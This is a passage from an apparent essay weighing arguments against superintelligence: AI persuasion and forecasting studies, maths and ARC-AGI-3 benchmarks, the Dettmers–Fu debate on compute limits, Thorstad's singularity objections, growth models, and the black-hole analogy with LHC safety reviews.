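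The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after coaching. They had practised against the AI, seen how well each of their conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place.

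| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its persuasive effect rose with the number of factual claims it made, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 when it had to slow down. The accuracy of the claims seemed to matter little.

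Narayanan and Kapoor could cite the tie as evidence that, message for message, the best people are as persuasive as a machine. But they also said that human slowness doesn't matter in most areas, and here it accounted for the machine's entire advantage. Outside an experiment, an AI doesn't have to write at human speed. Even if the machine beat people only by saying more, they were not near the limit of how persuasive a text conversation can be. The result may not hold for speech, or for friends and doctors whom people already trust. The researchers also stopped everyone from pasting in text, which may have slowed people who could otherwise have used prepared answers.

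In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

This still doesn't refute the prediction about self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed an earlier test in which people could give away a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly. Persuading someone to give a pound to sick children is very different from persuading a guard to open a prison gate. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level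 too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared. The study shows that AI can beat expert persuaders in a short text conversation, but it doesn't show whether anyone can talk people into seriously harming themselves.

### Forecasting

Forecasting skill appears to vary widely among people, so it is unlikely that everyone is close to the limit of possible accuracy. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that the best human forecasters, known as superforecasters, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But superforecasters might be near the limit.

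AI has recently caught up with human forecasters on some tests. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. These findings were for standard models. Small companies get better results by adding software that makes a model search for evidence, compare arguments and check its reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the platform's spring tournament, which had about fifty questions, and an AI came third. Forecasters on the site gave AI a 15% chance of winning the summer tournament. An AI won it in September, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

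An AI can win a forecasting tournament without being the best forecaster, because tournaments have so few questions that luck plays a large part, and not all of the best human forecasters enter. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled people on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means statistically indistinguishable performance, and compares the tournaments to exhibition matches. Its author works with Preseen, which builds these systems, so his caution goes against his interest.

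AI forecasting also has known weaknesses. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Astral Codex Ten reports that experts still think AI is worse than superforecasters at these questions. Nobody has properly tested AI on forecasts several years ahead, because good AI forecasters have not existed long enough.

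Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not *meaningfully* outperform trained people at forecasting, especially teams with tools. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, counts this prediction and their one about persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will. For forecasting, this is premature. AI has caught up with individual experts, but Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a tie if people were already near the limit. The test of their prediction is whether AI now stops improving.

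Daniel Reeves, who studies prediction markets, expects it to stop soon. In a 2010 study of sports results and box-office takings, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6%. If markets full of well-informed people do so little better than a formula, whatever they still fail to predict may be pure chance. Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. He compares Brier scores, which square the gap between the forecast and the result. Someone who says 70% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and lower is better. In the sports data, the markets scored 0.04 better than someone who always says 50%. On Metaculus, whose questions are mostly about politics and world affairs, professional forecasters scored 0.13 better, over three times the margin.

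Alexander also estimates how well the best possible AI could forecast. On a rough scale with the average person at 0 and perfect foresight at 100, he puts professional forecasters at 35 and the best human team at 40 to 50. He makes three guesses at the AI's score. If it gained as much as markets gained over formulas, it would reach 56. If it gained as much as the best team has gained over other superforecasters, it would reach 65. If people fell as far short of the best possible forecasting as they do of perfect chess, it would reach 85. Where a market gave a 50% chance to something that then happened, forecasters with these three scores would on average have said 54%, 56% and 62%.

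Those figures are approximate, some were produced with help from AI, and Alexander puts only about a 70% chance on machines going far beyond the best people. The figures support a weaker version of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, which is that even a forecaster much better than any person would usually be unsure what was going to happen. But the advantage could still be valuable, especially for a system that can research hundreds of questions a week.

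### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

Some of the fastest recent progress has been on tests that can't measure how far a machine exceeds people. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best AI scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best systems found it too easy for their scores to distinguish them.

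The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems across all tiers. Those errors explain only part of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect solver would still have scored 58%, far above the earlier score of 5%.

Mathematicians wrote the problems and knew the answers, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a machine can do mathematics that people can't. The machine may exceed any one mathematician in range and speed, but the test can't measure by how much once the machine gets every answer right. Unsolved problems are a better test, and *Telling the Future* notes that AI models can now solve important ones. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased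 model in October 2026, many with proofs that a computer can check. If they are correct, the model went beyond what people had achieved on those questions. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors, and a company's own announcement is weaker evidence than independent checking.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games, leaves less room for better-than-human performance because people can solve all of them. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September the foundation reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

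The scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and manages what it remembers. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which let it use features that OpenAI had designed for managing long records of earlier moves. The foundation treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between models, while the Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what Astra can do with good support. Neither score shows superhuman ability, because people can always solve these games, and a score of 99.9% shows only that Astra can match them.

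### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

All these comparisons concern particular tasks, and Kelly objects to the phrase "smarter than humans" because he thinks nobody can combine them into an overall ranking. If one person is better at languages and another at geometry, there may be no fact about which is smarter overall.

Russell first answers that a machine could exceed people in every dimension that matters, which would make it smarter than people however anyone weighed the dimensions. The usual definitions of superintelligence require nearly this. Kelly can reply that no such machine will exist, but in making that prediction he would concede that the concept has a meaning. People also compare many-sided abilities all the time. The points table in the decathlon is partly arbitrary, but an athlete who wins all ten events would come first under any table.

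Russell also replied that chimpanzees' better short-term memory does not protect them from people. The evidence for this advantage is weaker than the example suggests, because people who later practised the same memory task did about as well as the best-known chimpanzee. But Russell could have made the same point with a dog's sense of smell or a bat's hearing.

The example shows that one species can have power over another without being better at everything. It doesn't show that people are smarter than chimpanzees on a single scale, so it doesn't refute Kelly's point about dimensions. But that point doesn't imply there is nothing to worry about, because danger depends on power and not on whether a single number for intelligence exists.

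It is less clear that human power over chimpanzees comes from individual intelligence. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge that millions of people have built up and from the society that gives him access to it. She adds that geniuses live much like everyone else in their society, and that elephants don't rule over gnats despite being more intelligent. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive at the time, working on it.

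A single machine slightly smarter than any person might therefore gain much less power than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests. Large numbers of such machines could gain more. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing what humanity already knows and at working together, the two abilities she credits for human success. How much power this gave them would depend partly on whether people let them own property, hold jobs and make decisions.

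## Arguments from the cost and engineering of computers

Even if the laws of nature allow superintelligence, building it may cost more than anyone can pay. Some critics argue that chips are nearly as good as they will ever be and that each further gain in AI costs more than the last, so progress will stop before machines become much more intelligent than people. Events can prove this claim of practical impossibility right or wrong, because it depends on what engineers can make and what investors will spend.

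### Dettmers's case against AGI

Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, developed widely used methods for running large AI models on modest hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that people who expect AGI or superintelligence treat computation as abstract and forget that it is physical.

He starts with the movement of data. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and this takes longer when the memory is further away. Designers therefore put a small, fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits and larger, slower ones further out. Smaller transistors have improved arithmetic much more than memory, and memory now fills most of a chip. A designer could easily add more arithmetic circuits, but they would be idle until data reached them.

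Dettmers then claims that GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. He attributes the later gains to features that designers can add only once, such as lower precision. A chip that stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32 can handle about twice as many numbers at a time, and designers have since moved to 8 bits and then 4. A number needs at least one bit, so at most two halvings remain. Dettmers, who has studied low precision closely, thinks any further change would only trade memory against speed. He expects the gains from connecting chips more cleverly to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also thinks the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, is close to the best that physics allows.

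His last premise is that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. If the first step of improvement costs $1 million and each equal step after it costs ten times as much as the last, the sixth step costs $100 billion. Dettmers says cheaper chips used to offset this growth in cost but no longer do. In December 2025 he said scaling, or improving AI by using more computation, had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. He thinks a superintelligence couldn't keep progress going, because it would find little left to improve.

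Part of Dettmers's argument depends on his definitions. He requires an AGI to do physical work as well as intellectual work, and he expects robots to have limited effects because data about the physical world are expensive to collect. That expense would not prevent a machine from exceeding people at intellectual tasks alone. He calls superintelligence a fantasy because he says it assumes that intelligence can improve itself "without bound", but neither Good's nor Bostrom's definition requires this. He also says that human brains have reached their physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to supply two larger brains. Even if this is true, the limit comes from pregnancy and does not apply to data centres, which can draw on several power stations.

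The claim about rising costs is more serious because it doesn't depend on definitions and would apply to any method that relies on ever more computation. Cheap improvements in software would weaken it, and Dettmers has made some himself. In 2024 he worked with a small open model that could solve almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The model often got the names of functions slightly wrong when looking them up. Once Dettmers added a search for the nearest real name, it solved 7% of the problems. Making sure its commands ended properly raised this to 14%, and similar changes took it to 24%, almost level with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Dettmers could reply that he was only catching up, since the best models already solved about 30%. He expects a superintelligence to make the same sort of improvement, filling gaps in what AI can do without pushing the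 frontier much further.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, answered a week later in an essay, "Yes, AGI Can Happen". He is also a vice-president of Together AI, which sells AI computing and so has an interest in the answer. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that developers waste most of the computing power they already have. Training often uses only about 20% of the arithmetic the chips could do, and running models in everyday use often uses less than 10%.

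Fu's argument is a good reason to expect more progress from existing chips, but it delays the limit rather than removing it. Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would make training five times faster, and no developer will reach 100%. If each step of improvement takes ten times as much computing as the last, a fivefold gain isn't enough for even one. Much of the waste also comes from circuits waiting for data, which is the problem Dettmers described.

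Fu also calls current models a "lagging indicator", because developers trained the models of 2025 on older chips, and the largest clusters of new chips had not yet produced anything. Dettmers had suggested that Google's latest Gemini model might mark the start of a plateau, but by Fu's account it was too early to tell.

Dettmers and Fu debated a month later on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) and agreed on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Both thought AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, were already very useful. Fu said agents could help write the low-level programs that run on GPUs, some of the hardest code in the field. Dettmers advised people to use agents or be left behind. He is pessimistic about how far AI will go, but not about how useful it is now.

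### The end of Moore's law

People have predicted the end of progress in chips before. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which is 33 million times as many. Many forecasters in the 2010s expected the doubling to stop within a decade or so, and some thought it already had, but AI did not stall as those forecasts might have suggested.

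According to *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each of which does about 0.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Two years later, developers trained the largest models on about 100,000 H100s, the A100's successor, each of which does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Total speed rose about fourteenfold, because each chip was 3.3 times as fast and developers bought 4.2 times as many.

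This supports Dettmers on one point. More than half of the growth, measured in doublings, came from higher spending, and an H100 also cost more than an A100. AI companies made up for slower improvement in transistors by spending more, which they can do only while they have the money.

### Thorstad's five reasons

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes a narrower claim than Dettmers does. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues against the view that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He says his reasons don't show that the hypothesis is physically impossible, but they do put the burden of proof on its defenders, who he thinks have not met it.

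He begins with how much the hypothesis claims. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Growth this fast rarely lasts. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published an equation that predicted an infinite world population in 2026. The equation failed, but the population still more than doubled, from three billion in 1960 to about eight billion in 2026.

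Thorstad's next reason, which Aghion and colleagues also considered, is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars that companies spent on research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields grew more slowly. Chip manufacturers kept up with Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only by putting vastly more effort into research, as its productivity fell to an eighteenth of what it had been. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline.

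Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, made a similar case in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). Borrowing the phrase "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, he argued that even if AI improves exponentially, the problems it must solve to keep improving may get harder at an even faster rate.

Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. He again follows Aghion and colleagues, who argued that the tasks AI can't speed up would limit the gains from speeding up the rest. Dettmers found a small example when he spent more than a hundred hours building AI agents to handle his email. The agents wrote drafts, but he still had to open, read and correct each one, and when he timed himself, ordinary Gmail was faster. AI research also has slow parts, such as building chip factories and running large experiments.

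The fourth reason is that transistors are hard to keep shrinking. Those in the best chips are only about ten atoms across, packing them more tightly makes the chip hotter, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. These facts are strong evidence that shrinking can't continue indefinitely. They are weaker evidence against further progress from better software or from designs that do more with transistors of the same size.

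Thorstad's last reason is that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. But as Ord's chess example showed, a linear rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, so "linear" may not mean slow. Linear gains were also enough to take chess programs past every human player.

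Thorstad is strongest when he examines opposing arguments. The philosopher David Chalmers held that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than average, helped to create the computer, while the average person created nothing of the kind. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. One example can't show that the returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement.

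### When research effort grows with capability

The best reply to Thorstad accepts that ideas get harder to find. It points out that the number of researchers may grow even faster, because better AI means more AI researchers. An equation that Ord takes from growth economics shows when this would be enough:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is how efficiently AI systems use computing power, L is the amount of research effort and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 62%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and Thorstad gives evidence that it is above zero.

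Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes a year. With a fixed staff, each doubling takes 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as long as the one before, so progress slows down, as Thorstad expects.

If AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do the research, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers each time A doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(0.5−1), or about 0.71, times as long as the last, so progress speeds up even though ideas are getting harder to find at the same rate.

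| Doubling of A | Fixed staff, β = 0.5 (months) | AI staff, β = 0.5 (months) | AI staff, β = 2 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 17 | 8.5 | 24 |
| Third | 24 | 6 | 48 |
| Fourth | 34 | 4.2 | 96 |
| Fifth | 48 | 3 | 192 |

With AI researchers, L is proportional to A, so the power of A in the equation becomes 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, this power is more than 1 and growth is faster than exponential. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last, even when AI does all the research.

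The column with β at 2 matches a model that Sebastian Benthall proposed in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017). Bostrom had modeled a system's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Benthall noticed that Bostrom never considered recalcitrance that rises with intelligence. If effort and recalcitrance rise in proportion, they cancel out, and intelligence grows by the same amount every year with no explosion. Benthall did not regard this as decisive, because nobody knows how recalcitrance behaves.

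Thorstad's figures for Moore's law give a rough estimate of β for chips. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the effort needed to sustain that pace rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of the transistor count therefore made the next one only about 14% harder. That puts β at about a fifth of λ, well within the range that produces explosive growth. So Moore's law, the best-known example of diminishing returns, is not by itself a reason to think that automated research would slow down.

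The calculation leaves out too much to be a forecast. It assumes that research needs only researchers, but chipmakers also need factories, machines and materials. Productivity may also have fallen faster since 2014, as transistors approached the size of atoms. Forethought says AI could speed up its own progress through better software, better chip designs or more chip production. Software could improve without new factories, which are the slowest bottleneck, but researchers would still have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips. Ord points out that A in this equation measures efficiency, so an explosion in A would produce a huge number of AI researchers who would not necessarily be smarter than the first ones.

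### Progress up to late 2026

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Dettmers's suspicion of a plateau in late 2025 therefore looks wrong so far, though his deadline for the end of scaling has not passed.

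The index doesn't refute his rule about costs. Developers kept increasing the computation they used during those two years, so someone who believes in diminishing returns would expect steady gains. The index also shows no sign yet of an explosion.

METR's measurements appear to show faster progress. Its time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, was under four minutes for GPT-4 and about three and a half hours for GPT-5. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in early 2026, it was at least 16 hours. In January METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time closer to four months. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its set of tasks contains too few long ones. The newest systems have reached that limit, so the measurements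 can no longer show whether the trend is speeding up or slowing down.

AI already does a lot of the work at the companies that build it. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the second estimate, and people still supervised the work.

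The Capabilities Index is not climbing much faster than its trend, as it probably would be if the growing share of automated research had already multiplied the speed of progress. This fits Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. Writing code faster helps less if the results still have to wait for an experiment to finish or a person to check them. But most of the growth in automation happened within a few months, and a model takes longer than that to plan, train and release, so it is too early to conclude that automation will have little effect.

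### Power, chips and money

AI companies can still use much more computing power to train their models, but it will be expensive. Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* that a network of data centres across the United States could draw between 2 and 45 gigawatts for a single training run by 2030. If the connections between the data centres were good enough, that would allow 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much as GPT-4 needed. A developer who wanted more power could pay for new power stations, but would have to plan three to five years ahead.

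Epoch identified fast memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor as two bottlenecks behind the shortage of AI chips. It expected manufacturers to expand both, and to be able to supply the equivalent of 100 million H100s for a single training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Such shortages can delay a project by years, but manufacturers can relieve them by adding factory capacity.

Money may run out before power or chips do. A system for training the largest models cost about $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–35 billion in 2026, roughly six times as much. If the cost kept rising sixfold every two years, it would reach about $150 billion in 2028 and more than $5 trillion in 2032, around a sixth of annual US GDP. Spending won't keep growing at that rate for long unless AI earns enormous sums.

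Vladimir Nesov concludes in *Slowdown After 2028* that the computation used to train AI will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT's release in 2022 would then take 20 to 25 years. He thinks that if AI has not reached the crucial levels of capability by about 2030, reaching them may take decades. New methods, or AI that does research well, could shorten the wait.

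These are good reasons to doubt confident predictions that superintelligence will arrive within a few years, and better reasons to doubt that it would follow human-level AI within days or weeks. A slowdown would delay superintelligence, but progress at a quarter of the present speed would still pass the human level eventually if it continued. To show that progress would stop short of superintelligence, a critic would have to work out how capable the best affordable system could be and find that it wasn't capable enough. Dettmers asserts something like this without doing the calculation, and Thorstad doesn't claim it.

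## The comparison with a black hole near Earth

Some critics accept that people could in principle build a superintelligence, but say the danger is too unlikely to deserve attention. One of their arguments compares it with a black hole. Russell, in *The Future of AI*, the slides for a 2021 lecture at Berkeley, gives the argument in one sentence: nobody worries about unlikely disasters such as "black holes materializing in near-Earth orbit", so why worry about superintelligent AI? It has four steps:

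1. A black hole that appeared near Earth would be a catastrophe.
2. Nobody should spend effort on preventing this, because it is so improbable.
3. Superintelligence is the same kind of case.
4. So nobody should spend effort on superintelligence either.

Russell names no one here either. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), he puts the arguments he thinks weakest in a section of *Human Compatible* called "Instantly Regrettable Remarks" and attributes them only to "well-known AI researchers".

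The first two steps are reasonable if the black hole is as heavy as a star, because it could throw planets out of their orbits and nobody knows how to stop one. The argument therefore depends on the third step, which assumes that superintelligence is about as improbable as the black hole. To check that assumption, we need to know how improbable the black hole is and how astronomers can tell.

### How often a black hole comes close

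A heavy black hole can't appear from nothing, because energy can't. It would have to travel here, and the likeliest candidates are black holes that formed when very heavy stars collapsed. The average number that come close in a year is

rate = n × πr² × v

Here n is the number of black holes per unit of volume, r is the distance that counts as close, and v is their speed relative to the Sun. In a year, a disc of radius r around the Sun sweeps through a cylinder with length v and end area πr². Multiplying the cylinder's volume by n gives the number of black holes inside it.

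There is about one star per ten cubic parsecs near the Sun (a parsec is 3.26 light-years), and roughly one star in a thousand is heavy enough to become a black hole. That gives about 10⁻⁴ black holes per cubic parsec. The first lone black hole astronomers identified, in 2022, moves at about 50 kilometres a second. We can set r to 100 astronomical units (100 times Earth's distance from the Sun). This is generous, because it is more than three times Neptune's distance from the Sun, and a black hole that passed there would disturb the outer planets far more than Earth.

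In parsecs, the target area is 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ and the distance travelled in a year is 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. The rate is then

10⁻⁴ × 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ × 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ a year

or one visit every 260 trillion years, about 19,000 times the age of the universe.

The number of black holes is the least certain input, because a lone black hole gives off no light. The nearest known one is about 1,560 light-years away, but a density of 10⁻⁴ per cubic parsec implies that the nearest of all is probably within 50 light-years. The estimate still stays tiny with much less favourable inputs.

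| Inputs | Visits a year |
|---|---|
| First estimate | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Ten times as many black holes | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Four times the speed | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Ten times the target radius | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| All three changes together | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The formula ignores gravity, which pulls a passing black hole towards the Sun. Including this pull raises the first estimate by only about 8% for a black hole ten times as heavy as the Sun.

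Observations of ordinary stars provide a check. Astronomers estimate from Gaia space telescope measurements that about 20 stars pass within one parsec of the Sun every million years. The 100-unit target has an area about four million times smaller than a circle one parsec in radius, and black holes are about a thousand times rarer than stars. Dividing the rate for stars by both numbers gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ a year, close to the first estimate.

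Kelly's comparison with an asteroid strike is more favourable to people who worry about superintelligence. An asteroid ten kilometres wide, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, hits Earth about once in a hundred million years, which is more than two million times as often as a black hole comes close. NASA spends over a hundred million dollars a year on finding asteroids and learning to deflect them, so governments will pay to prevent some very improbable disasters, at least when they can do something about them.

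Much smaller black holes may also exist, left over from the first moments of the universe. Nobody has found one, but they could make up some or all of dark matter, the unseen matter whose gravity holds galaxies together. Suppose they make up all of it, and each weighs 10¹⁴ kilograms, as much as an asteroid four kilometres wide. Several a year would then come closer to the Sun than Earth is, and one would hit Earth about every 160 million years. The impact would not cause a catastrophe. The black hole would be hundreds of times narrower than an atom and would pass through Earth in about a minute. By a rough calculation, it would release only as much energy as a few tonnes of TNT along the way.

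### Making black holes in a collider

People might also make a black hole, and some physicists hoped to. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, smashes protons together at energies of up to 14 TeV (a TeV is a trillion electronvolts). If gravity works as usual at short distances, making a black hole takes about 10¹⁶ TeV, far beyond any collider. But in some theories, space has extra dimensions. Scientific American's *Has Anyone Created a Black Hole on Earth?* explains that gravity may seem weak only because some of its force leaks into them. Gravity would then be much stronger at very short distances, and a few TeV might be enough to make a black hole.

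Scientific American's *Quantum Black Holes* presented this as an exciting prospect and said that with luck it might happen as early as 2007. One reason for the excitement, according to *Black Holes at the LHC* (2008), is that a collider would offer the first chance to test Stephen Hawking's prediction that black holes give off radiation and shrink.

Physicists' reasons for thinking colliders were safe changed as their theories changed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) traces the public worry to 1999, when journalists asked whether RHIC, a new collider near New York, might make black holes. Physicists answered that no collider would have enough energy for the foreseeable future. Theories of extra dimensions soon undermined that answer. In 2003 a group at CERN argued instead that any black hole a collider made would evaporate almost at once through Hawking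 radiation. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) found that theorists had mostly taken this for granted, and critics began to question it because nobody had observed the radiation.

Another argument needs no theory of how black holes evaporate. Cosmic rays, mostly protons from space, have been hitting Earth since it formed. When a proton of energy E hits a proton at rest, the energy available to make something new is

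√(2E × mc²)

where mc², the energy of a proton at rest, is about 0.00094 TeV. To match a 14 TeV collision in the LHC, a cosmic ray needs about 100,000 TeV. About 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least that much energy have hit Earth so far. The most energetic one on record had about 300 million TeV, enough for a collision of 750 TeV. If collisions like these could destroy a planet, Earth should have gone long ago.

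A commentary in APS Physics, a magazine of the American Physical Society, accepts this argument for anything that would get stuck in Earth, but says a black hole with no electric charge might not get stuck. In the theory it discusses, such a black hole would be a thousand times smaller than an atomic nucleus. One made by a cosmic ray hitting a proton at rest would keep most of the cosmic ray's speed and pass through Earth after a few glancing collisions. In the LHC, two protons meet head-on and their motions largely cancel, so a black hole made there might be slow enough to stay inside Earth and grow.

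### White dwarfs and neutron stars

The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano dealt with this exception in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). For the LHC to destroy Earth, several unlikely things would all have to be true:

1. Extra dimensions would have to make gravity strong enough for the LHC to produce black holes.
2. Hawking radiation would have to fail, so that the black holes lasted.
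3. The black holes would still have to lose their electric charge. Otherwise those that cosmic rays produced would have stopped inside Earth, and Earth's survival would show that they are harmless. But the usual theory of how they lose charge depends on quantum effects much like those behind Hawking radiation, so something would have to prevent one process and leave the other working.
4. The black holes would have to grow fast. *Probing the Improbable* summarises the calculation: if the extra dimensions alter gravity only at distances below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to swallow Earth than the planet has left.

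Giddings and Mangano then asked what else would happen if all four were true. A white dwarf, the remnant of a star like the Sun, can pack the Sun's mass into a ball the size of Earth. A black hole shooting through it would pass through more than 300,000 times as much matter as it would in Earth, enough to stop it. Black holes that could consume Earth quickly would consume a white dwarf even faster, because its matter is denser. Cosmic rays hit white dwarfs too, so the older ones should have disappeared. But astronomers can see white dwarfs that are billions of years old. Neutron stars are denser still and provide a similar test. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no basis for concern about black holes from the LHC within Earth's natural lifetime.

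If one argument fails, another still applies. If black holes don't evaporate, those made by cosmic rays should at least stay charged and stop inside Earth. If they also lose their charge, the old stars show that they grow slowly or don't exist. The LHC has since run for years without producing a detectable black hole.

The review process was less impressive than the result. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the CERN theorist John Ellis told *Physics World* that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion". *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* criticises the physicists who reviewed RHIC for at first calling a risk of about 1 in 10,000 that it would destroy Earth "a comfortable margin of error". MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* (2010) raises the possibility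 of groupthink, because particle physicists were judging their own machine.

A few opponents went to court without success, including a German chemist who took CERN to the European Court of Human Rights. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) calls one such attempt "the world's most extreme application for a preliminary injunction". A preliminary injunction is a court order to stop something until a trial. Judges had to weigh the loss of a great experiment against the risk that it might destroy the planet.

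Physicists still do this kind of safety analysis for new machines. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeated it for a proposed 100 TeV collider. Sokolov and Pshirkov calculated how many black holes the collider might produce, how many Earth would capture, and under which theories they could grow dangerously within the lifetime of the Solar System.

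People have done little about passing black holes, which nobody can prevent, but they studied the danger of artificial ones carefully because they were about to switch on a machine that might make them. The second step of the critic's argument is therefore false for artificial black holes, which are the kind most like superintelligence because people might make them.

### Natural hazards and deliberate projects

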